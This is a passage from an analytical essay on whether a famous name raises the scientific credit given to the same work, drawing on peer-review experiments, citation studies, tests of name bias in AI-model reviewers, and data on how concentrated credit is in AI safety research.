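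Heesen's main objection is that stars may just have been lucky. That weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because a record only has to be somewhat informative for the argument to work. A bigger problem is that the extra credit often lasts for decades, although a name adds credibility only until other laboratories have confirmed the finding. Strevens's defenders would have to say that the credit rewards the help the name gave at the start.

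Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, question whether credit follows contribution. They simulated communities of 100 equally able scientists in which two people made the same discovery at the same time. The others learned of it one by one through their contacts, and each credited whichever discoverer their nearest informed contact credited. A discoverer won if at least two thirds of the community credited them. Older scientists, who had more contacts, won more often. In a version where one group had initially found it hard to enter the field, members of the established group won 42.3 percent of contests against the newcomers and lost 16.7 percent, and the rest were ties.

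Strevens could answer that well-connected discoverers do contribute more, because they get the news to more people. This answer is convincing when the discoverers have worked to spread the idea. Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal. Schelling later wrote an accessible book that encouraged readers to try small versions on a table top, which seems to be a large part of why people remember him. The answer is less convincing in the simulation, where the winners did nothing except arrive early.

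### How a name can serve as information

The third premise is a claim about evidence, and a little algebra shows when it holds. A reader who wants the best estimate of a paper's quality should combine what the paper shows with what is normal for authors of that standing:

estimate = *w* × (what the paper shows) + (1 − *w*) × (average for authors of that standing)

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when readers judge papers more accurately. If quality and readers' errors both follow bell curves, the best weight is *w* = *V*/(*V* + *E*), where *V* is the variance in quality among papers by authors of that standing and *E* is the variance of the reader's errors.

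Suppose a paper looks like a 5 on some scale of quality. Papers by eminent authors average 6, and papers by unknown authors average 4. If the reader's errors vary as much as the papers do, *w*, the weight on the reader's own impression, is 0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5 if the author is eminent and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 if the author is unknown. The reader rates the same paper a full point higher under the famous name without making a mistake. For a much better judge, with a *w* of 0.9, the estimates are 5.1 and 4.9.

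The gap between the estimates is always (1 − *w*) times the gap between the averages. Names should therefore matter most when quality is hard to judge and very little when it's easy. Researchers can test this prediction by putting different names on the same work.

Heesen draws a similar contrast between fields. In laboratory science, readers have to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described, including many small checks that no paper can list, and the laboratory's name helps readers decide whether to trust them. In mathematics, the full argument is on the page, so a competent reader can check it without knowing who wrote it. This slightly overstates the difference, since a very long proof can be as hard to check as an experiment.

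Ignoring names therefore discards useful information. *The status-reversal heuristic* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues for judging work as if its author had no status, but admits that this is "anti-Bayesian". Bayesian reasoning combines new evidence with what one already knows, including the author's track record.

Readers could also be wrong about the averages. Suppose both groups' papers average 5, but readers believe the averages are 6 and 4. At *w* = 0.5, their estimates will average 5.5 and 4.5. If they revise their beliefs to match, the next round of estimates will average 5.25 and 4.75, and the error will keep halving. But readers can correct themselves this way only if they read the unknown authors' papers. If they use names to decide what to read, they may never find out that they were wrong.

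### What the shortcut costs authors

Using names in this way makes readers more accurate on average, but it puts good authors who aren't yet known at a disadvantage. Suppose a reader reads only papers whose estimated quality is at least 5. At *w* = 0.5, the reader will read an eminent author's paper if it looks like a 4, but an unknown author's paper has to look like a 6. Economists call this statistical discrimination when employers judge job applicants partly by the average for their group.

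Heesen showed that even an editor who cares only about quality can favor authors whose work she knows. The editor knows the average quality of some authors' work but not of others', and accepts papers that she expects to be good enough. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a short reply to Heesen, gives a numerical example. Authors' averages vary around 0, each author's papers vary around that author's average, and referees' reports vary around the paper's true quality, all with a variance of 1. If the editor accepts papers whose quality she expects to be above 2, she accepts 5.1 percent of papers by authors she knows and 4.2 percent of papers by the rest, although the two groups are equally good.

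The difference for individual authors is much larger. If an author's papers average 2 in quality, the editor accepts half of them when she knows that average and about 24 percent when she doesn't. If they average 0, she accepts about 0.2 percent when she knows the average and 1.7 percent when she doesn't. Readers gain a little when the editor knows the authors, because the accepted papers average about 2.51 in quality instead of 2.47, and she finds more papers that meet her standard.

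Heesen cites three studies of economics and accounting journals that are consistent with this. They found that papers by authors connected to the editor went on to attract more citations, though the connections themselves may account for some of those citations. In *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, Heesen and Romeijn similarly trace some editorial biases to the statistics of the decision rather than to prejudice. But a name often reveals the author's sex, and an editor who undervalues women's work may lose more quality through that prejudice than she gains by knowing the authors.

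Heesen argues that the editor's decisions do the unknown author an injustice even though they help readers. He considers them a case of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls "testimonial injustice", in which a listener is to blame for giving a speaker too little credibility. The editor could avoid it by hiding authors' names from herself as well as from the referees. Heesen is inclined to extend the argument to bias based on an author's employer, but acknowledges that many people consider an employer a valid signal of quality.

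*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* proposes a way to keep the information without the unfairness. The editor spends less reviewing effort on authors she knows, for example by getting one report on their papers and two on everyone else's. With the right numbers, she accepts 4.2 percent of the papers from each group. This equalizes the groups' acceptance rates but not the chances of individual authors. An author whose papers average 2 still has a 50 percent chance of acceptance if the editor knows that average and a 24 percent chance if she doesn't.

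Readers also lose when the shortcut hides good work. In 1932 John von Neumann published a supposed proof that no deeper deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found a flaw in it in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964 and got the credit. As Rubin and Schneider point out, Bell, unlike Hermann, could also cite a working theory of the kind von Neumann had ruled out, so reputation explains at most part of the difference in credit.

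### Where facts run out

Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can try to find out how much better the average paper by an eminent scientist is, how accurately readers judge papers without names, and whether readers give names more weight than the formula justifies. If eminent and unknown scientists did equally good work on average, or if readers could judge papers almost perfectly without names, a name would add no useful information and Strevens's argument would fail.

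Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed that the averages are 6 and 4 and that *w* is 0.5. An unknown author with an excellent paper could still object to being judged by other people's work, and an editor could answer that she owes her readers the best journal she can produce. Evidence can show how much each side loses, but people would still have to decide how much unfairness to authors is acceptable for the sake of a better journal.

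The purpose of credit is also a question of value. Someone who thinks credit should reward discovery will side with Sakoda, and someone who thinks it should reward benefit to other people may side with Schelling, even if they agree about who published what and when.

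## Does a famous name raise the credit given to the same work?

Critics and defenders of concentrated credit disagree about how much of that credit depends on the author's name rather than the work. Researchers can test this by showing different people the same work under different names.

### What reviewers do when they see a name

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this with a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so the names differed in fame but not in employer. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

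A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and those who agreed to review received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
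| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

If reviewers' opinions of the paper follow a bell curve, Smith's name raised them by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with no name, and Inoua's lowered them by about 0.4. These effects are very large and would probably have determined whether the paper was published, since the journal publishes 93 percent of the papers it asks authors to revise after the first round.

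An author's record can be a useful clue to a paper's quality, and Huber and colleagues did not measure how much better Smith's papers usually are than Inoua's, so the reviewers may have been reasonable to favor Smith. But reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, something they could have checked for themselves. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which a good first impression improves people's ratings of everything else.

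Other invitations named the author from the start, as many journals do. Of the researchers who replied, 39 percent agreed to review Smith's paper, 31 percent agreed when the invitation gave no name, and 29 percent agreed to review Inoua's. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed judged it less harshly than those who found out later. This offset part of the penalty for Inoua's name, and the remaining difference between his name and no name was not statistically significant. So for journals that name authors in their invitations, the evidence that a famous author benefits is much stronger than the evidence that an unknown author is penalized.

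All of this comes from one paper at one journal. The authors also differed in fame about as much as they could, and Smith won his prize for work on experiments in economics, which is close to the journal's subject. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested a more ordinary range of names at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Most of the 500 submissions had four reviewers each, two who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not.

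Authors counted as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including three or more at earlier meetings of the conference. For papers of the same apparent quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, having an author at one of the top 50 computer science universities by 1.58, and having one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. A paper with a 25 percent chance of a favourable review would therefore have about a 35 percent chance with a famous author and 41 percent with an author at one of the four companies. By comparison, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about 3.2.

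Reviewers who saw names were no more generous on average, so their extra support for famous authors came at the expense of other papers. When choosing which papers they would like to review, before reading any, they also picked fewer (about 20 each, compared with 25 for reviewers who couldn't see names) and favoured those from top universities and companies.

The multipliers may be too high. Tomkins and colleagues measured a paper's quality by the scores of the two reviewers who couldn't see names, but such reviewers' scores correlated only weakly with each other (0.38). If famous authors do write better papers, scores this rough will miss part of the difference, and the multipliers will include that part as if it were an effect of fame. Huber's experiment doesn't have this problem, because every reviewer read the same paper.

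Tomkins and colleagues also review older experiments. In the best known, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Three were recognised. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. The new names may not have been the cause, because Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and peer review is inconsistent even when nobody changes the names. When a leading machine-learning conference sent some papers to two separate committees, the results implied that a second selection would have kept only 38 to 64 percent of the accepted papers.

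Kanu Okike and colleagues used a better design. They wrote a fake submission about training surgeons to communicate and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers who finished their reports, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. Rebecca Blank ran the largest experiment, randomly assigning 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to reviewers who could or couldn't see the authors' names. Her results are harder to reconcile with the Matthew effect, because hiding the names made little difference to authors at the top and bottom institutions, while those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

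*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences, with 21,535 articles in total, and finds that people new to a conference are under-represented where reviewers see authors' names. Seeing the names may put newcomers at a disadvantage, but conferences choose their own rules, and those that hide names may attract newcomers for other reasons.

### What happens to citations when a scientist becomes more eminent

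Because the name on a published paper is hard to randomise, Azoulay and colleagues looked for cases where an author's status changed after a paper was published. They studied 424 biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment brings money and great prestige, and investigators can add the institute's name to their affiliation. To exclude work the money might have paid for, Azoulay and colleagues counted citations only to papers the scientists had published before their appointment.

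They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize in the same fields but not the Hughes appointment. The papers in each of the 3,636 pairs had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had received nearly the same number of citations up to the year before the appointment. If status alone brings credit, the new Hughes investigator's paper should receive more citations than its match after the appointment.

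Across all the pairs, the appointment raised citations only slightly, and the gain soon faded. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear gain. Those published the year before got about 24 extra citations over the next ten years. Similar papers by the other scientists averaged 68, so the increase was about 35 percent, enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Azoulay and colleagues call this relatively small. It seems substantial for those papers, but they made up only about 15 percent of the sample.

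Among these recent papers, the gain was largest where quality was hardest to judge, as predicted. It was about 2.6 citations a year in less prominent journals and 1.3 in more prominent ones. It was also larger for papers on new topics and for papers that drew on several fields. Investigators who were already highly cited gained about 0.3 citations a year and the others about 2.9, presumably because readers already knew what to expect from the highly cited group.

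The matching controlled for quality least well in the most recent papers, because a paper from the year before the appointment had hardly any citation history. The institute may have appointed people whose latest work was unusually good, in which case some of the 24 citations reflect merit. Azoulay and colleagues showed that the extra citations came mostly from outside the small elite that supplies the selection panel, so panel members citing their own choices can't explain most of them. But other scientists could have seen the same merit in the papers.

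The study may also understate the effect of fame, because it compared eminent scientists with other prizewinners. It provides little evidence of how readers would react to learning a name they had never heard before.

Azoulay and colleagues also tried a more common but weaker method, comparing the investigators' papers with papers that similar scientists wrote after the appointment. The investigators' papers seemed to earn about ten extra citations each, or 12 percent, but requiring both papers to be in the same journal removed more than a third of this advantage. Much of what looks like an effect of status in such studies may therefore come from differences between the papers.

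Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack found a natural experiment in which authors' names were hidden more or less at random. Engineers submit proposals for internet standards to the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose announcements sometimes shortened the list of authors to "et al." Azoulay and colleagues report that people were less likely to download a proposal when this hid a high-status author than when it hid a low-status one. So a name can affect what people choose to read, even if it has little effect on what they later cite.

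### When a preprint reveals the authors

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. But authors may post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before review begins, and a reviewer who has seen it knows who wrote the submission. ICLR publishes its review records, including those of rejected papers, so researchers can check whether the authors' reputation matters more for papers with a preprint.

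Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026, which reviewers rated from 0 to 10. They sorted the authors' institutions into ten tiers, with the top ten universities and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the highest. When a paper's authors averaged one tier higher, its rating was 0.050 points higher if it had no preprint and 0.071 points higher if it had one. Over the nine steps from the bottom tier to the top, the gap between those two figures adds up to about 0.19 points. The gap falls to about 0.14 points if we use only the most prestigious author's tier, and to 0.06, which is not statistically significant, if we use only the first author's.

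Most of the link between reputation and ratings was present even in papers without a preprint, where the average rating rose by about 0.45 points from the bottom tier to the top. Reviewers may have guessed some of the authors, but the most likely explanation is that people at highly ranked institutions submit better papers on average. This supports the defenders of concentrated credit, who think much of it is earned.

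Zhao and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, because authors with early preprints tended to come from more prestigious institutions and may differ in other ways too. This seems too confident, because many reviewers will never have seen the preprint, and counting their reviews as if they knew the authors makes the effect look smaller than it is. Another reason for caution is that Yanai Elazar and colleagues studied five years of ICLR and found that posting a preprint early had a small effect on acceptance, about the same for more and less reputable authors.

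Even an effect of up to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale could change decisions, because reputation mattered most for papers near the line between rejection and acceptance, and hardly at all for very good or very bad ones. When reviewers' scores don't settle whether to accept a paper, a senior reviewer called an area chair decides. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined these decisions directly, using 10,416 borderline papers from ICLR 2019 to 2025 and comparing papers with the same average score.

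Borderline papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were less likely to be accepted than those with one, by 0.5 percentage points in one half of the data and 1.6 points in the other. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points where none had. Borderline papers made up about 38 percent of eligible submissions, so if chairs treated the other papers equally, the gap across all eligible submissions would be about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

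The evidence for the gap itself is mixed. To test whether it could be due to chance, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly reshuffled the labels that marked which papers had a top-25 author. In the data up to 2025, shuffled labels often gave gaps as large as the real one. They then repeated the analysis on 5,486 borderline papers from ICLR 2026, using methods they had fixed in advance. The gap was 2.8 points, and only about 3 percent of shuffles gave one that large. This is better evidence, though it comes from a single year.

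Papers from institutions ranked 11 to 25 had an advantage of 1.7 points over papers from outside the top 25, but those from the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points. If chairs were simply deferring to prestige, the top ten should have gained most. In Blank's economics experiment, too, middle-ranking institutions gained most from visible names.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable gap in the reviewers' scores and concluded that the disparity arises when the chair decides. This probably doesn't conflict with Zhao's result, because the sample contained only borderline papers, which by definition have similar scores. It excluded any paper that a famous name had lifted well above the line or an unknown name had left well below it.

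### Whether papers from lesser-known institutions faced a higher bar

A gap at equal scores could arise without bias. Chairs read the paper, the full reviews and the authors' replies, so they may notice merits that an average score leaves out. If papers from top institutions have more of these merits, a fair chair would accept them more often.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate merit from bias by looking at what happened to the papers later. Suppose a chair accepts papers from top institutions if their quality is at least 5, but requires a 6 from everyone else. Among borderline papers, the accepted papers from other institutions should then turn out better on average than those from top institutions, because the chair rejected the weaker ones. Their rejected papers should also turn out better, because they include papers between 5 and 6 that the chair would have accepted from a top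 institution.

The 27 tests compared papers by institution, country and the authors' apparent gender. For accepted papers they used citations, two measures of novelty, and a measure of how far a paper displaces earlier work. For rejected papers they added the prestige of the venue that eventually published them. Lower acceptance rates combined with better later outcomes would indicate that a group faced a higher bar, but none of the tests found that combination. Ten couldn't produce a usable margin of error. For institutions, every statistically significant result was in the opposite direction. Among both accepted and rejected papers, those from outside the top 25 institutions later got fewer citations than those from the top 25.

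This is decent evidence against the cruder kind of prejudice, in which chairs badly underrate outsiders and reject their good work. If that were common, and later citations were a fair measure of quality, accepted outsiders should have been cited more than accepted insiders.

But later citations may not be a fair measure of quality. Suppose the outsiders' accepted papers deserve 110 citations on average and the insiders' deserve 100, because the outsiders faced a higher bar. If readers give papers from top institutions 15 percent more citations than they deserve, the insiders will end up with 115 and seem to have written the better papers. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how widely the authors had been cited before, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this advantage. They also traced only about 70 percent of the rejected papers, so the rejected outsiders could have done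 noticeably better or worse than the rejected insiders, depending on what happened to the rest.

The tests also can't detect a chair who uses names accurately. Suppose that, at equal scores, papers from top institutions are slightly better on average. A chair who gives them exactly the right amount of extra trust will accept papers of the same expected quality from both groups. Later outcomes won't reveal a higher bar for outsiders, because outsiders as a group didn't face one. Yet an outsider whose paper is as good as an insider's is still less likely to be accepted. The null result is therefore evidence about whether chairs underrate outsiders on average, but it can't show that the name made no difference to any particular paper.

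The preprints suggest that it did. The gap almost vanished for papers without a preprint, when chairs had no easy way to know who wrote them. If chairs were responding to merits in the manuscript, the gap should have been about the same size with or without a preprint, because those merits would have been equally visible. Top institutions might be especially likely to post their best work early, which could produce the same pattern. If they aren't, the simplest explanation is that some chairs knew who the authors were and took it into account.

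### AI models as reviewers

Unlike a person, an AI model can review the same paper twice as if for the first time, so researchers can keep the paper and the reviewer fixed and change only the named author. The results also matter in practice, because some machine-learning conferences now use AI models in reviewing or allow reviewers to use them.

Zhao and colleagues had five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI rate 600 ICLR papers. For each paper, a model received either no author information or one of three descriptions, ranging from a "less established researcher" to a senior one with over 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the high-reputation description than with the low-reputation one. The difference for Claude Opus 5 was 0.5 points.

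Showing the models more of the paper barely reduced the gap, which averaged 0.39 points when they saw only the abstract and 0.32 when they saw the whole main text. A careful judge should rely less on the author after reading more, so the models may not have been using the information very sensibly. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what appears to be the same setup.

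The ICLR reviewers' ratings shifted by at most 0.19 points, but many of these reviewers probably never learned who wrote the papers, whereas the AI models were told the author's standing outright. The smaller shift is therefore weak evidence that people care less about reputation than AI reviewers do. Huber's reviewers, who saw Smith's name on the manuscript, were strongly influenced by it.

Universities' names seem to have a weaker effect. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) had nine older or smaller models review 252 ICLR papers under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. Most pairs of ratings were ties, but when they differed, the highly ranked university usually got the higher rating. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had the largest gap, favoured the highly ranked university in 25 percent of comparisons for accepted papers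 and the lower-ranked one in 7 percent. Listing 100 publications in leading venues for the author made more difference than the university. Some models gave the author's affiliation as a reason, as in "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible rating before it picks one. This average can shift even when the final choice doesn't. By this measure, a small model called Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 69 percent of comparisons for accepted papers, though its final ratings did so in only 4 percent. They call this a hidden bias. The result shows that the preference is more consistent than the final ratings suggest, but not that it is strong, because a difference as small as a hundredth of a point counts as favouring a university.

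The pattern holds outside machine learning. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) describes a test that varied the author names and institutions on 30 economics papers. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rated papers higher when they carried the names of leading male economists and elite institutions than when the same papers had no names.

Howell and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on ten published papers from across the sciences. They invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. Across more than 400,000 responses, the less prestigious universities lowered the model's quality scores by about 1 percent when it acted as an editor and 0.6 percent when it acted as a reviewer. The share of recommended rejections rose from 6.7 to 7.2 percent for these universities,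 but that difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. A less prestigious university hurt women more than men, which was one of the more reliable findings. All ten papers had already passed peer review at a good journal, so few were close to rejection, and names might matter more for weaker papers.

Howell and colleagues argue that this must be bias rather than sensible use of evidence, because the papers were identical and so the university's name carried no information about them. But the reviewers didn't know the papers were identical, and for a reviewer who sees one copy, the university may still be a clue to the paper's quality. As with Huber's experiment, the results show that the name affected the verdict, but not that reviewers gave it too much weight.

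### Why names sway reviewers more than citations

Smith's name roughly tripled a paper's odds of avoiding rejection, while the Hughes appointment had almost no effect on citations to papers more than a year old. The results differ partly because the studies compared very different people. Huber's reviewers saw the name of either a Nobel laureate or someone they had probably never heard of. Azoulay's study compared two groups of prizewinners, one of which had become somewhat more eminent than the other.

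Reviewers also know less about a paper than researchers deciding whether to cite it after publication. Reviewers are often among its first readers, and may have little besides the manuscript and the author's name to go on. Later researchers know that it passed review at a particular journal, and may have seen others use or criticise it. The author's name matters less as this information builds up, which fits Azoulay's finding that the appointment helped papers that had only just come out.

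Peer review also turns small differences in opinion into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a famous name raises reviewers' opinions of a paper by a fifth of a standard deviation. That would raise a 50 percent chance of acceptance to 58 percent, but a 2.3 percent chance to only 3.6 percent. This is why the effects at ICLR are concentrated among borderline papers. Citations have no single threshold. They come from many people, most of whom need a paper for a particular purpose and will cite it whoever wrote it.

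The small effect on citations also excludes any advantage an author's fame gave in getting into a journal, because Azoulay and colleagues compared papers in the same journal. That was a sensible way to hold quality fixed, but if fame got a paper into a leading journal and its citations doubled as a result, the comparison would show no effect of fame.

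## How concentrated credit is in AI and alignment research

How much the status effect matters to small groups in AI depends partly on how much of the field's credit the large labs already hold. The most detailed comparison comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies or six American universities. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, a broad label that covers alignment but also privacy, bias and testing. (The journal *IEEE Access* published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, which draws on the same papers.)

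### Citations to companies and universities

Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided each paper and its citations among institutions by their share of its authors. Suppose a paper has 200 citations and ten authors: four at Google DeepMind, one at Stanford and five at universities outside the sample. Google DeepMind gets 0.4 of a paper and 80 citations, Stanford gets 0.1 of a paper and 20 citations, and the other half is not counted. If each institution got full credit, Google DeepMind and Stanford would get 200 citations each.

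| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| **All five companies** | **1,527** | **119,845** | **78** |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
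| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |
| **All six universities** | **3,578** | **78,858** | **22** |

The companies wrote 30 percent of the papers and received 60 percent of the citations. Google DeepMind (counted here with the rest of Google) had more citations than the top four universities combined. But the companies differ a lot. Microsoft's papers averaged 32 citations, barely more than the University of Washington's, so a big company's name doesn't guarantee many citations.

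In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Most of this lead disappears if we count papers instead. After the adjustment for authorship, the universities published 438 safety papers and the companies 255, though Google DeepMind still published more than any single university. The companies' citations came mainly from work on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while the universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

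Older data show the same split between output and attention. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's research-data project ETO, covers about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers, but Google came first among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, followed by Stanford and MIT.

The gap also shows up in some subjects that companies rarely write about. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, universities published 36 papers related to finance and companies published nine, yet each group's papers had about 1,740 citations in total. Company papers on misinformation and similar abuses averaged about 69 citations, while university papers averaged about 26. The gap was reversed for marketing and hiring, where company papers averaged about 8 citations and university papers about 17. All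 of these comparisons use very few papers, so one popular paper could change any of the averages.

One popular paper can change how institutions rank. Strauss and colleagues report that their data seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's citation total by 73 percent, to about 30,700, and move OpenAI from slightly behind Stanford to well ahead.

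Other choices could bias the results in either direction. OpenAlex, the public database that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. They didn't do this for Meta, and think they probably underestimated the companies' influence as a result. They also counted research blog posts by Anthropic and OpenAI, which increases those companies' paper counts and probably lowers their averages. Forty-three papers in the final dataset had no citation count.

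A bigger problem for small groups is that the sample includes no independent researchers or nonprofits in their own right. The six universities are among the most eminent in computer science and presumably benefit from the Matthew effect themselves. The method also gives some of the small groups' credit to others. If an author lists both Stanford and a small nonprofit, Stanford gets that author's whole share. If a researcher at a nonprofit leads a project with four co-authors at Anthropic, Anthropic gets 80 percent of the citations, because they are split equally regardless of author order. Small groups may well be even further behind the labs than Stanford is, but these data can't show that.

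Some evidence suggests that companies' lead in AI as a whole has shrunk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. Industry produced 17 of them in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, while academia produced the most in every year. The six seem to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, since Google alone was named on seven of the 2024 publications. The list also relies on OpenAlex, so it may miss what the labs publish on their own websites. Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024, and mention reporting that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons.

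### Papers with industry funding

Companies also pay for research by other people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) studied 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences, using the acknowledgements to identify each one's funders. The data end in 2022, so they cover almost nothing since ChatGPT came out.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
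|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The median industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or nonprofit funding, a gap that a few famous papers couldn't produce. But these funding categories are a poor guide to who wrote the paper. A university team's paper counts as industry-funded if the team had a Google grant, while a paper written entirely by Google employees counts as unfunded if it doesn't acknowledge any funding.

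Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. These percentages exaggerate the gap. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each, and it usually grows more slowly than the group does. For example, 100 papers with 50 citations each have an h-index of 50, or 50 percent of the papers, while 1,000 papers with 50 citations each also have an h-index of 50, or 5 percent. Industry-funded papers were by far the smallest group, so this calculation favors them.

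Gnewuch and colleagues found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and wrote that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variance. The correct share is the square of the correlation, about 1.8 percent. The gap between the medians can still be important, because citations vary so much within every group that even a factor that doubles the typical paper's count can explain very little of the total variance.

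Companies citing one another's research can't explain much of the gap. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers more than average, but only by about two percentage points, and the other two groups favoured papers from their own group more strongly. Since industry funded only about a tenth of the papers, most of the citations probably came from papers it didn't fund.

### Who leads safety papers, and whose names are on them

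Between 2019 and 2026, three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety, according to a count that used a language model to sort titles and abstracts. The count includes NeurIPS only up to 2025. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, led 46, and Google DeepMind led 42.

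The order changes if a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it. Google DeepMind then has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. So Google DeepMind led only about two in five of its safety papers. OpenAI led at most 42 of its 74, because it wasn't among the top three by papers led.

The difference between leading a paper and being on it matters because readers tend to remember the name they already know, as Zuckerman's laureates said of their papers with junior colleagues. If a MATS fellow does most of the work and a mentor at Anthropic is a coauthor, people may well remember the paper as Anthropic's. The counts don't measure how often this happens, but they suggest that it could happen often.

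The ranking of lead organisations is rough. The language model that chose each paper's lead organisation was lenient towards universities and nonprofits, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila's members had only co-authored or mentored. Fellowship programmes like MATS could count as the lead even when only the acknowledgements mentioned them. The search also covered only a fixed list of organisations and missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations.

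Even so, the large labs' names appear on only about a tenth of the 2,328 conference papers on safety. These conferences reject most submissions, so acceptance is itself a form of credit, and most of that credit goes to people outside the large labs. But the count leaves out a lot of safety research that appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts, and an accepted paper may still go unread.

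A much smaller dataset is meant to cover the research that people in the field consider important. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They started with landmark papers, added others from social media, online forums and searches for prominent researchers, then checked the list against four reading lists by experts. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

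Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more of these papers than any other institutions. But universities were at the centre of the co-author network, on a measure that favours institutions whose collaborators are themselves well connected. The labs scored much lower, which suggests that they mostly write papers with their own staff. Authors with more than one affiliation across the papers connected much of the network. They were fewer than 10 percent of all authors but over 60 percent of the quarter who most often linked others.

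The labs' prominence in this set is some evidence that they have a large share of the recognition, because papers got into the set by being recognized. For the same reason, their prominence can't show whether they deserve that share. If people in the field overlook good work by small groups, that work will also be missing from a list of what those people consider important.

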